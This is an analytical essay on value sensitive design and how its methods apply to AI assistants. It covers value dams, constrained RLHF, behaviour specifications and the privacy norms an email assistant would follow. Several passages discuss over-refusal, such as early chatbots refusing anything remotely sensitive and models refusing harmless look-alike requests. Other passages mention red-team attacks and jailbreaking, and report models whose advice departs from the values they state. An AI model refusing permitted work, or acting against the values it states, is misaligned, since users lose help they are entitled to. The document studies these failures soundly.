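A value dam is an option that a team drops because even a few stakeholders strongly oppose it. Miller, Friedman and two others introduced the idea in a 2007 project to design a system for a large company's software engineers to share code and knowledge. *Integrating Technical with Other Investigations*, a University of Washington handout for a course on value sensitive design, describes the method as a way to translate data on users' views and values into decisions about features.

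The team asks stakeholders how strongly they feel about each design option. It removes the value dams, which are options that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose, and gives prominence to the value flows, which are remaining options that a good share find appealing. Friedman and colleagues report that projects have set the threshold for a dam at around 7 to 10% of stakeholders, but they say the right figure is an open research question.

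The method applies to rules as well as software. In the 2007 project, the team used it to choose technical features and company policies that would balance privacy, anonymity and reputation. Researchers on the phone app for monitoring teenagers used it to identify when the app should not collect certain data.

Tamara Denning and colleagues used value sensitive design for pacemakers and other implanted heart devices. A password protects such a device from attackers, but medical staff may need to get past it. The researchers showed patients rough models of possible solutions, including a bracelet printed with the password and a tattoo that encoded it in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. They then dropped the ones that patients found objectionable. Comparing the options on security alone would not have shown how patients felt about wearing one for life.

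### Four ways to handle conflicting values

Dams and flows deal with disagreement between people. For conflicts between values, van de Poel distinguishes four strategies.

A team can weigh the values against each other and look for the best total, as in cost-benefit analysis, but this requires a common unit. If the team can only rank the options under each value, a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. With three or more options, no method of combining the rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single value determines the result. Measuring everything in dollars or points avoids this problem, but people's answers about exchange rates are unstable. For example, they typically demand more money to give up a piece of countryside than they would pay to keep it.

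A team can instead set a threshold for each value and accept any design that meets them all. In 1987, two engineers seeking a replacement for CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, identified substances with acceptable toxicity, flammability and atmospheric lifetime. The leading candidate, HFC-134a, met all three thresholds. With this method, a team doesn't have to decide how much of one value to trade for another, and it can take some thresholds from laws or technical standards. But thresholds can produce silly results, because a substance that is far better for the climate fails if it is slightly too flammable.

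A third strategy is to reason about what a value was supposed to protect and then specify it differently. This resolved a dispute over refrigerator coolants. Environmental groups objected that HFC-134a, a nonflammable coolant, warms the atmosphere much more than flammable ones do. Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant, and a German certification institute approved the refrigerator as safe. The definition of safety had changed from a coolant that doesn't burn to a refrigerator that is very unlikely to explode. Other European manufacturers followed. The danger is that a team can redefine a value until it demands very little.

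Innovation, the last strategy, adds a new option. Dutch planners wanted to prevent floods by closing off the Eastern Scheldt estuary, but that would have destroyed its tidal ecology. Engineers eventually built a barrier that can open and close. It sacrificed some flood safety and some of the ecology, but much less than either a solid dam or no dam would have.

### Two answers to one request

An invented example shows how much the choice of method can matter. A doctor asks a note-drafting assistant for everything a patient has said about illness in his family. The full answer names each relative and their illnesses, while the partial answer leaves the relatives out. Doctors rate the full answer 9 out of 10 for helpfulness and the partial answer 6.

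The hospital then asks 100 people mentioned as relatives in such notes how much each answer would harm them. Nobody objects to the partial answer. Ten people rate the harm from the full answer at 10 out of 10, perhaps because a cousin works on the ward, and the other 90 rate it at 0, so the mean harm is 1.

If the hospital weighs the two values, it multiplies the mean harm by a weight w and subtracts the result from the help. The full answer scores 9 − w and the partial answer scores 6, so the hospital chooses the full answer whenever w is below 3. A dam that blocks anything at least 5% of people strongly oppose would block the full answer however helpful it was, because 10% strongly oppose it.

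If all 100 relatives had rated the harm at 1, the mean and the weighted score would be the same, but there would be no dam, since nobody would feel strongly. A weighted sum treats a mild nuisance to everyone and a disaster for a few as equal when they have the same average. That seems fine for deciding the length of a note, but not for deciding whether to expose someone's illness to a colleague.

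Innovation would be better than either answer. The assistant could write that a parent or sibling had bowel cancer without naming the relative, which tells the doctor nearly everything she needs to judge the patient's own risk. If doctors rate this version 8.5 and no relative objects, it beats the partial answer outright and the full answer at any weight above 0.5. The hospital would still have to check whether relatives object, because if a patient has no siblings and only one living parent, the description identifies that parent.

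### How Anthropic measured the trade-off in 2022

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic studied the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness when chatbots trained this way were still new. They deliberately left both words undefined and let paid crowdworkers interpret them.

The workers talked with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they attacked the model, for instance by asking it to plan a bank robbery or trying to provoke toxic language, and chose the *more harmful* response. The less harmful response was then treated as the better one during training. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness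 and 42,000 for harmlessness.

The team trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, keeping the total at 42,000. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, meaning it picked the wrong response more than half the time. For example, a model trained only on helpfulness will tend to favour the response with the workable robbery plan, which the attackers marked as harmful.

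Mixing the data helped a great deal, especially for large models. The team also tried giving harmlessness more weight in training:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Here the loss measures how badly the reward model predicts people's choices. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, part of the apparent conflict between the two values came from smaller models failing to distinguish the two kinds of request.

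Many early versions of the chatbots gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The team traced this partly to its data. Refusing is easy to learn and scores well on harmlessness. And because workers collecting harmlessness data always chose the worse response and continued from there, the data contained many examples of what not to do but few of how to handle a harmful request well. The team wanted the chatbot to act more like a "hostage negotiator", who explains why a request is harmful and tries to change the person's mind. As a partial remedy, the team trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and it recommended that others collect harmlessness data by asking workers to choose the best response instead of the worst.

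The workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, which is the kind of information a value dam requires. The team used this to discard the weakest preferences but counted the rest equally, so it left most of the information about strength out of training. The workers were also the attackers, not the people a bank robbery would hurt, so even their strong preferences would not have shown what those people could tolerate.

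In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic team kept the same division between helpfulness and harmlessness. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, then trained it to be harmless using a model's judgements instead of people's.

### Training under a limit

A single reward model has to combine help and harm in one score. *Safe RLHF* (2023) keeps them apart. Annotators compare responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The first set of comparisons trains a reward model r and the second a cost model c, which gives more harmful responses a higher score. Training then aims for the most helpful responses whose average cost stays within a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the problem in this form:

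maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is a request, y is the response, E is an average over requests and responses, and d is the limit. To solve it, developers turn the limit into a penalty and maximize:

E[r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d)]

During training, the weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Developers therefore choose how much harm to allow, and training determines how heavily to weigh harm against helpfulness to meet that limit.

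This resembles van de Poel's thresholds and spares the developer from guessing a weight, but the threshold applies to average harm. Suppose the hospital applies it to the invented example with a limit of 0.5 and leaves out the usual penalty for straying from the original model. If λ is below 3, training favours the full answer, the average harm is 1, and λ rises. If λ is above 3, training favours the partial answer, the harm is 0, and λ falls. λ settles around 3, where the assistant gives each answer half the time. Average help is then 7.5 and average harm is 0.5, which exactly meets the limit, but half of the notes still name the relatives.

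The average also covers different requests. If one request in ten concerns a patient's family and the rest harm nobody, the assistant could name the relatives every time and still have a mean harm of 0.1. *Safe RLHF* starts from the stricter condition that every response should be harmless, but replaces it with the average because nobody can guarantee that every possible response to a request is safe.

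*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that *Safe RLHF* offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a statistical guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, and proposes its own way to apply the trade-off as the model writes, without retraining it.

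Constraining the distribution should catch a response that is rarely given but very harmful. It might miss one that is very harmful to a few people, because the cost model has already merged everyone's judgements into a single score for each response. Suppose the 100 relatives had to say which answer was more harmful. The 10 would choose the full answer, while the 90 who see no harm in either would split evenly, making the total 55 to 45. Under the formula that turns choices into scores, the gap in cost would be only about 0.2, the logarithm of 55/45. If the hospital discarded weak preferences, as Anthropic did, only the 10 would be left, and all of them would choose the full answer. The objectors' influence on the scores would therefore depend heavily on a minor decision about how to clean the data.

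### From refusals to partial answers

For several years, developers mostly taught models to refuse requests that looked dangerous. Models trained this way refuse users whose harmless requests look dangerous, a problem researchers call over-refusal, and they fully help users who disguise a harmful purpose. Many requests are also dual-use, meaning the same information serves both harmless and harmful purposes.

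In 2025, OpenAI changed its training to judge the safety of the model's output instead of the user's apparent intention. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how the model first learns to reason about written safety policies. A reward then penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for both direct help and indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. The invented partial answer, which scores 6 for help and does no harm, would do well under this reward, while a bare refusal would earn little.

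The researchers report that the new training improved safety on dual-use requests, made the remaining failures less severe and substantially increased helpfulness. Part of the evidence comes from comparing GPT-5, which had this training, with the older model o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. All the evidence comes from the company that sells the models, but the result fits what Bai's team suspected three years earlier, that a model does better when it has been trained on good responses to bad requests.

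Others have kept the refusal but tried to make it more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model towards explaining its refusal and offering a constructive alternative as it writes. The model still refuses the request, which is sensible where even a partial answer would be dangerous.

Partial answers also make over-refusal harder to measure. Researchers can give a model harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process, and count how many it refuses. This works when the model either answers or declines. A model that gave everyone cautious generalities would have a refusal rate of zero, but a doctor who asked what dose is lethal so that she could avoid it would be no better off than if the model had refused. A fair test would have to measure whether people got what they legitimately needed, and be paired with a test of harmful requests, because a model can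 score perfectly on either test while failing the other.

### Rankings in behaviour specifications

Developers also settle some conflicts in writing. The simplest way is to rank values strictly, which works like giving the higher value infinite weight. If avoiding harm always came first, the assistant would give the partial answer even if a single relative rated the harm at 1. If helpfulness came first, it would give the full answer even if all 100 rated the harm at 10.

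Anthropic's and OpenAI's specifications both avoid these extremes when they address harm to third parties, mostly by adding a threshold. Anthropic's constitution combines two of van de Poel's strategies. Its rule against helping operators cause significant harm to third parties is a threshold, and its list of factors for judging a possible harm is a form of weighing. The list includes severity separately from the number of people affected, so Claude could give the 10 relatives more weight than their share of the average.

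OpenAI's Model Spec ranks people more clearly than it ranks values. Its chain of command can resolve a dispute between a hospital and a doctor about the format of a note, but not one between the doctor and a patient's relative who gives the model no instructions. In that case, the outcome depends on how the model applies the value of minimizing harm.

Neither approach has anything like a value dam, which removes an option when a fixed share of people strongly object to it. Adding one would be difficult because a model mid-conversation has no survey of the people it might affect. But a developer could run the survey beforehand and write the result into the specification as a rule, such as never naming a patient's relatives.

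### One tension or many

The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness covers several kinds of conflict, which differ in whose interests are at stake. In Bai's data, the harmful responses included both plans for a bank robbery, which threaten outsiders, and toxic language, which may only offend the person who worked to provoke it. If a nurse asks for more videos at midnight, the harm is to her own sleep, and the conflict is within one person. If a chemist and a poisoner send the same question, the conflict is between two users. If a developer worries about a scandal, the conflict is between the user and an institution, although the refusal may look the same to the user.

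These cases call for different solutions. The nurse can accept a risk to herself once she understands it, but not one on a patient's behalf. The chemist might prove who she is. A developer's reputation arguably shouldn't limit a user's access to medical facts at all. If all harms share a single weight, a developer who raises it to protect relatives mentioned in medical notes also makes the assistant more reluctant to tell an adult about the risks of her own climbing trip.

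The single label is reasonable to defend because annotators can apply it quickly, and a capable model may learn the distinctions from examples without anyone naming them. The finding that larger models lose less from mixing the data partly supports this. But a model can only learn distinctions that people make in their judgements. When crowdworkers mark one response as more harmful without saying to whom, their labels don't record whether consent would have made a difference. Separate labels for harm to the user and harm to others would take little more effort to collect.

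### Whether dams give small groups a veto

Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise tends to reflect the views of powerful stakeholders. Relatives named in a medical note are unlikely to take part in the negotiation, and value dams exist to protect such people without requiring them to bargain.

The veto can also work against other vulnerable people. Suppose 6 of 100 patients strongly oppose leaving relatives out, because a doctor who doesn't know about a hereditary cancer in the family may miss the patient's own. A 5% threshold then blocks the partial answer as well as the full one, leaving only the version without names. If nobody had thought of that version, the hospital would have had no acceptable option. A team that counts objections to adding a feature but not to omitting it would not notice this problem.

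Whether objectors can block an option also depends on whom the team counts. Ten objectors among 100 relatives are 10%, well above the threshold. If the hospital pools the relatives with 900 doctors and patients who don't mind, the same ten people are 1% and the dam disappears. Small samples also make the result depend more on chance. In a group of 20, a single objector is already 5%. If only 3% of all relatives strongly object, there is a 46% chance that a random group of 20 will include at least one objector and so block the option. If 10% object, there is a 12% chance that the group will include none. The hospital could use the interviews to find out why people object and a larger survey to estimate how many do.

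Finally, dams measure how strongly people object but not whether they have a good reason, so Manders-Huits's objection to VSD also applies to dams. For example, if five per cent of a hospital's patients strongly opposed notes that list a man's husband as his next of kin, a team that applied the dam mechanically would remove the husband from the notes.

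## From abstract values to norms and requirements for AI behaviour

Nearly everyone agrees that an AI system should respect privacy, but an engineer cannot build anything from that agreement alone. A less common problem is a rule that anyone can check but that has no clear purpose. In 2013 van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy, a tool for turning a value into something an engineer can build and for tracing the result back to the value.

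### Values, norms and requirements

The hierarchy has values at the top, then norms, which state what a value requires in a particular kind of situation, and then design requirements, which someone can check. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports a lecture in which van de Poel used housing for laying hens as an example. The value is animal welfare. Two of the norms are that hens should have enough living space and that they should have a nest to lay in. The first leads to requirements such as at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

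Van de Poel calls the move from values down to norms and requirements "specification". The designer provides each element "for the sake of" the one above it, such as floor area for the sake of living space, and living space for the sake of welfare. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) lists four things this phrase can mean. The lower element may be a means to the higher one, or a goal that contributes to it. It may also make the higher one possible without contributing directly. For example, a log of what an assistant has read lets its user object but does not protect anything. Or the lower element may remove an obstacle, such as a consent form that is too long to finish.

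Specification requires judgement because nobody can deduce the figure of 450 square centimetres from the importance of animal welfare, even with every fact about hens. Someone can accept the value and reject the number without contradicting herself. Van de Poel tests a norm by asking whether it is an appropriate response to the value and whether meeting it would be enough. People can still disagree about the answers, but they are then disagreeing about a specific norm.

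An audience member at the lecture asked whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel replied that the question matters morally but his approach does not cover it. A team could therefore carefully specify every value for a product it should not build.

### Privacy for an assistant that reads email

Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant read her email to answer messages and arrange appointments. One message is from her brother about his cancer diagnosis. Before specifying a privacy requirement for the assistant, the developer has to decide what privacy means. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions. Privacy as secrecy means that others don't know the information. Privacy as control means that people decide what to share with whom. Privacy as contextual integrity, a term from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, means that information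 flows only where it is appropriate in a given setting. For example, most people are happy for their doctor to have their medical data, but not for their employer to have it.

Control and contextual integrity lead to these two invented hierarchies:

| Conception | Norm | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The assistant reads only what the user has agreed to | In 1,000 test tasks, the log shows no message opened from a folder she has switched off |
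| Control | Nothing leaves the mailbox without her permission | Every outgoing message has a logged approval of its exact text |
| Control | She can take information back | A day after she deletes a message, the assistant cannot reproduce a test phrase from it |
| Contextual integrity | Health details stay with the people the sender meant to tell | When asked to write to an employer, the assistant leaves out a relative's diagnosis in at least 995 of 1,000 drafts |
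| Contextual integrity | People who write to the user keep some say over what they told her | The assistant warns her before it forwards someone else's health details to a new recipient |
| Contextual integrity | Gossip from one setting does not affect decisions in another | The assistant ranks job applicants the same way whether or not the mailbox contains a friend's gossip about one of them |

The two assistants would act differently if the user told them to forward her brother's message to her manager to explain why she needs Friday off. The first would show her the text, get her approval and send it, which would meet all three of its requirements. The second would have to warn her before sending it. But the second assistant is not always stricter. If a clinic asked for her date of birth to confirm an appointment, the second could reply at once, because clinics normally have that information.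 The first would have to wait for her approval.

Both hierarchies are defensible. The first respects an adult's authority over her own mailbox, and European data protection law also relies heavily on informed consent. The second protects the brother, an indirect stakeholder who never agreed to an assistant reading his message. Neither set of numbers follows from its norm, since 990 out of 1,000 drafts would be about as easy to justify as 995.

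The Delft Design for Values Institute report argues that van de Poel's diagram needs a fourth level, between values and norms, for choices about what a value means. This is useful because changing a threshold will not settle a dispute about what privacy means. In the lecture, van de Poel suggested having different stakeholders draw their own hierarchies to find out where they really disagree. The report also quotes Nissenbaum's example of a hospital record system. Designers might protect privacy by letting only authorized staff open each field, while a critic who understands privacy as control might want the system to give access only to the patient by default.

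Van de Poel also points out that people can agree on requirements while disagreeing about the values behind them. Someone who believes in control and someone who believes in contextual integrity would both want the assistant to leave the diagnosis out of a letter when the user hasn't mentioned it.

A requirement that works for one product may be of little use in another. Aizenberg and van den Hoven specify privacy as informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. They implement confidentiality with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. This protects stored records well from outsiders, but it would not stop an assistant allowed to read the mailbox from putting the diagnosis in a letter.

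### Umbrello and van de Poel's changes for AI

A system that learns can change after it is installed, so it may lose the properties its designers gave it. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to select returns for closer checking. To avoid bias, the designers exclude ethnicity, and then postcodes, which can stand in for it. The network may still learn a bias from unrepresentative data or from tax officials' past decisions. It may even behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote or can find by inspecting the network.

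Umbrello and van de Poel therefore adapt VSD for AI. Their process has four phases: analysing the context, identifying values, formulating requirements and testing prototypes. A team repeats these phases as needed. The values come from three sources, and a value's source affects the form of the requirement derived from it.

1. Some values are ones the design should promote. Umbrello and van de Poel take these from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health. They usually become criteria to meet as fully as possible.
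2. Others are ones the design must respect. An EU expert group listed four for AI: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. These mostly become limits that no acceptable design may cross.
3. The rest come from the people and circumstances around the particular product. They also affect how the team interprets the other two groups.

For the email assistant, saving the user time would be a goal to maximize, while sending nothing without approval would be a limit. The distinction helps because a team that treated both as goals might accept a few unapproved emails in return for faster replies. The first source fits less well, since an email assistant has no obvious Sustainable Development Goal to promote.

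Umbrello and van de Poel use seven existing principles for socially beneficial AI for the middle level of the hierarchy. Some are specific enough to serve as norms, such as the principle that designers should state falsifiable requirements and release a system in small steps. But "situational fairness" is hardly more specific than fairness, so a team that adopted it would still have to do most of the specification.

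The most important change is to continue the process after release. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend starting with small trials and gradually expanding them, much as researchers do with new drugs, and redesigning the system if it develops unwanted effects. The tests should cover people's behaviour as well as the software. Users may tire of constant approval requests, as the Mozilla team found with cookies. After six months, the assistant's log might show that a user approved every message, even though the user had stopped reading them. The assistant would still meet its second requirement, but the user would have lost the control that the requirement was meant to provide.

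Monitoring can also show that the designers misunderstood the value. Van de Poel gives the example of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, which people found intrusive even when it wasn't recording. Its designers had to think about privacy in a physical space as well as privacy of information.

Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate their process with Corona Datenspende, an app that let Germans donate smartwatch data during the pandemic. They applied the process after other people had already built the app. The example therefore shows which questions the process raises, but does not show that a team using it would build a better app.

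### IEEE 7000

Engineers have also written a similar process into a formal standard, IEEE 7000-2021. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, began work on it in 2016 and approved it five years later. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) explains the method behind the standard. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the project and the main author of the early drafts. The article calls the VSD community the method's main predecessor and adopts VSD's distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders, so VSD's influence on engineering practice is well documented in this case.

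The standard has four main processes:

1. The team describes how the system will operate, where, and with which outside partners.
2. It elicits values from stakeholders and ranks them. Ethical theories guide the questions: one asks about benefits and harms, another about effects on people's character, and a third about duties.
3. It turns the most important values into ethical value requirements, which may be technical or organizational.
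4. It analyses what could threaten each of these requirements and derives system requirements that reduce the risk.

IEEE's (2021) summary of the standard emphasizes traceability, meaning that someone can follow a value from the first description of the system through to its requirements. This documents van de Poel's "for the sake of" relation. An engineer who later wanted to remove the email assistant's warning about forwarding could look up which value the warning served.

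Spiekermann and Winkler tested the method with a telemedicine start-up, where doctors would talk to patients by video and refer them to highly rated specialists. The analysis identified 20 stakeholders, including young doctors who had not yet had time to earn good ratings. It also showed that the start-up depended on other companies, since patients would lose trust in it if hackers got into its cloud provider, however secure its own systems were. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore want companies to include their direct partners in the ethical analysis and to check that they can access the relevant parts of the partners' systems. A small company that builds an email assistant on somebody else's language model would probably find this difficult.

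Spiekermann and Winkler also answer the objection that VSD has no ethical theory. They argue that values exist independently of anyone's opinion, so a chief executive who considers privacy outdated cannot make it less valuable, and that people become aware of values through feeling. This gives a team grounds for rejecting what some stakeholders want, but only if the team accepts a contested philosophy. People's feelings about the brother's diagnosis could also differ as much as their opinions.

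*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) describes the IEEE 7000 series as highly developer-centric, because ethical deliberation takes place during design and nobody outside enforces the result. The paper contrasts these voluntary standards with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

### How language models get their norms

A team that cannot inspect a system's workings can still set requirements on its inputs and outputs. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) proposes a two-stage approach. People first translate values into norms, and then into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs only. They then observe whether the system meets those requirements. A team could check all six requirements for the email assistant in roughly this way.

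Developers of language models have instead mostly written a behaviour specification, trained the model on it and then tested the result. Training of this kind began with Constitutional AI in 2022. In its first stage, the model answered a harmful request, used a written principle to criticize its answer and then rewrote it. The developers trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in 2024, trains a model to recall the relevant policies and reason about them before answering, so the developer doesn't have to include the policy text with every request. OpenAI's later training for safe partial answers also starts with reasoning about written policies. Anthropic uses Claude to write training examples based on its constitution.

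This path has counterparts to all three levels of the hierarchy, but they are less closely connected.

| Level | In IEEE 7000 | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The team elicits and ranks them for one product | The developer states them for every use |
| Norms | The team writes them with stakeholders | The developer writes some, and the model works out the rest |
| Requirements | The team derives them and records which value each one serves | The developer writes tests, which need not match particular norms |

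The step from values to norms is the easiest to leave implicit. Suppose a specification states that a model should respect the privacy of people outside the conversation. During training, a judge model compares two replies to the user who wants to forward her brother's message. One forwards it and the other warns her first. The reply that the judge scores higher in effect determines whether the model treats privacy as control or as contextual integrity. Training may include thousands of similar comparisons, but they leave the developer with scores instead of a stated norm that the brother, or anyone else, could dispute.

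Published specifications reduce this problem by including worked examples. An example settles similar cases, much as a legal precedent does. But an example about a celebrity's home address would give little guidance on a brother's illness.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that representing the content of human norms is not enough to align a system with them. For example, a model might still send the diagnosis even if it can recite the privacy rule perfectly.

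Some researchers leave out norms and give the model only the name of a value. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, asked a model to continue 1,000 dialogues with a short response that "aligns with the value" named in the prompt, for each of Schwartz's ten values. They scored the responses from 0 to 1 by whether a classifier found the value in them. The average score was 0.83, compared with 0.57 for a neutral prompt. The score for self-direction rose from 0.39 to 0.85, but the score for conformity rose only from 0.44 to 0.54.

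The experiment used an old model with 13 billion parameters, and the classifier was often wrong. The more basic limitation is that the score measures only whether a text expresses a value, so an email could score high on security and still have the brother's diagnosis attached.

A developer who has a norm can train it into the model or put it in the prompt, but the two are not equivalent. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared them inside several open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each value, they averaged a model's internal activity over responses that expressed the value and over responses that didn't, and took the difference as the direction for that value. They did this once with no instruction about values and once with a prompt telling the model to prioritize the value. The two directions partly overlapped. The part specific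 to trained values made the wording of responses more varied, while the part specific to prompted values made the model follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation.

It also affected jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. The company behind the email assistant should therefore not assume that a privacy rule it tested in a prompt will work the same way after training, or that adding the rule to a prompt will change nothing else.

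### What models say they value and what they do

OpenAI admits that its models fall short of its Model Spec, but the email company cannot learn from this how often its assistant will break a rule. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) measures a related gap, between the values a model endorses when asked and the values in its advice. The study gave models requests for advice drawn from a set of 4,941 scenarios. Its third author, Hua Shen, also led the work on bidirectional alignment.

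For each scenario, the model first labelled each of Schwartz's ten values according to whether good advice should encourage it, discourage it or be neutral about it. It then generated the advice twice, once directly and once after four written reasoning steps. Another model classified which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. The main score is 1 if the advice always matches the labels, and random answers scored about 0.3.

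| Model (500 scenarios) | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

All four models did better than chance but were far from consistent, and reasoning made three of them slightly worse. GPT-4o's reasoning often included power, achievement or stimulation, but its advice left them out. Security and universalism carried over into the advice more often. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback favours socially acceptable answers, but they did not test this.

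The scores probably exaggerate the gap between a model's stated values and its advice. Advice that doesn't mention a value counts as neutral about it, so a model that endorses security but gives a short answer about something else loses points for being brief. The judge's labels also agreed only moderately well with people's (kappa of about 0.62). A second measure, which counts a move from "encourage" to "neutral" as one step, gives a better idea of the gap's size. On this measure, GPT-4o's direct advice differed from its stated values by about 3.4 steps in total across the ten values, and its advice after reasoning differed by about 3.6. Reasoning therefore added little to a gap that was already large.

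These results are not strong evidence against deliberative alignment. The researchers asked models to reason about values in a prompt, whereas deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about specific policies. Three of the models are also old or small by 2026 standards, and the newest, Gemini 3 Flash, improved with reasoning.

Rakshit and colleagues built a system in which other models check for missing or distorted values and correct them. Correcting the final advice worked better than correcting the reasoning. For the email assistant, this favours checking the outgoing message, as the requirements in both hierarchies do, over relying on thoughtful reasoning about privacy beforehand.

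### Rules and judgement

The best argument for leaving norms to a model is that rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. Spiekermann and Winkler imagine a household robot with a rule to always tell the truth. When an oppressive regime's police come to the door, it tells them where the family is hiding a dissident. Similarly, if the email assistant had a rule never to disclose health details, it would refuse to answer a paramedic who wrote to ask about an unconscious user's allergies.

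Anthropic's constitution mostly favours judgement for this reason, while keeping a few absolute prohibitions. It also recognizes that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and are harder for a user to talk a model out of. These advantages all matter when strangers can email the assistant.

A developer who leaves the model to specify a norm also loses a chance to consult people. In VSD, the brother could say during specification that a warning isn't enough and that he wants to be asked. If the model specifies privacy separately in each conversation, he has nothing to object to until his diagnosis has reached someone's manager.

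People may also think of norms that a model trained to be helpful would be unlikely to apply. Aizenberg and van den Hoven describe a way to separate the goal of an activity from what people gain by doing it themselves. A robot can lift a patient out of bed safely, but a nurse who does so also builds a relationship that makes the patient more likely to be honest about symptoms. Similarly, an assistant can write a polite reply to a letter of condolence, but a friend of the user might say it shouldn't, because the letter deserves a reply from the user herself. That norm is about whether the assistant should do the task at all, so comparing two well-written replies would not reveal it.

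A developer can combine rules with judgement. They could write firm requirements for harms that are serious and easy to recognize, such as sending a third party's diagnosis to an employer, and leave the tone of a reply to the model. For the cases in between, van de Poel's hierarchy also works from the bottom up. The developer could collect several hundred of the assistant's decisions about forwarding, work out which norm would explain them, and ask users and the people who write to them whether they accept it. The developer should infer the norm from the assistant's actions, because the reasons a model writes down may not match them. If the assistant kept relatives' illnesses private but not their debts, the developer could ask the relatives whether that was right.

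## Why context-bound methods struggle with general-purpose and autonomous AI

Asking relatives about the norm behind an email assistant's past decisions helps only if the assistant keeps making decisions the same way. The team that redesigned Mozilla could assume their sidebar would behave consistently, because a programmer had written code that showed a red entry for every third-party cookie. Nobody can write such code to control how a language model uses its discretion.

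The argument that VSD cannot cope with general-purpose models and agents goes like this:

1. A VSD team needs a known context, meaning that it knows roughly who will use the product and for what.
2. It needs buildable requirements, which designers can turn into features of the product.
3. It needs able judges, people who can tell whether the finished product honours their values.
4. It needs stable behaviour, so that the product does in use what it did in tests.
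5. General-purpose models and agents weaken all of these assumptions.
6. VSD can therefore help to find out what people want from such a system, but it cannot make the system comply or show that it has complied.

VSD researchers could fairly object that they have never needed perfect knowledge or stability. The Mozilla team, for example, changed its definition of consent after watching people use the software. The assumptions can be partly met, so it matters how far today's systems depart from them.

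### One model in many contexts

VSD relies on context early in a project. *From design intentions to critical practice* (Pozzi and Tacq, 2024) describes a process in which a team specifies the intended values at the start of planning and then derives technical specifications from them. With a general-purpose model, the team cannot list every stakeholder or assume that the same behaviour will serve the same value everywhere.

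In the social media posts that Li and colleagues collected, people who mentioned ADHD or autism were often strongly positive about chatbots. Posts about schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were more negative. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design for particular conditions instead of offering everyone the same chatbot. People choose what they post, so the posts are weak evidence about chatbots' effects on health. But they suggest that a chatbot's constant availability and encouragement may help one person organize her day and harm another, and the developer often won't know which person is using it.

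Safety engineers have a similar problem. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, note that general-purpose AI is already part of clinical assistants and of systems that explain an autonomous car's decisions. They warn that its complexity can exceed the context-specific bounds of established safety assurance methods. These methods are much older and more formal than VSD, so VSD's difficulty with general-purpose AI cannot be due only to a lack of rigour.

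Knowing the context of one product may not be enough. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) describes component cascades, in which behaviour compounds as one part of a system feeds the next, and stakeholder cascades, in which different companies in the supply chain influence different aspects of the behaviour. At the hospital, the speech recognition might miss the "don't" in "I don't drink any more". The language model would then write a fluent sentence about the patient's current drinking, and the hospital's template might put it at the top of the note. Each component could have done well in its own tests, and no single company would have designed the result.

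### Requirements that designers cannot simply build in

Li and colleagues contrast traditional software, in which developers can encode a value deterministically, with language models, which learn values from large datasets and represent them probabilistically. Training can make violations rarer but usually cannot rule them out. Suppose the email assistant only just meets the invented requirement to leave a relative's diagnosis out of 995 in 1,000 letters to an employer. Over a million such letters, it will disclose about 5,000 diagnoses.

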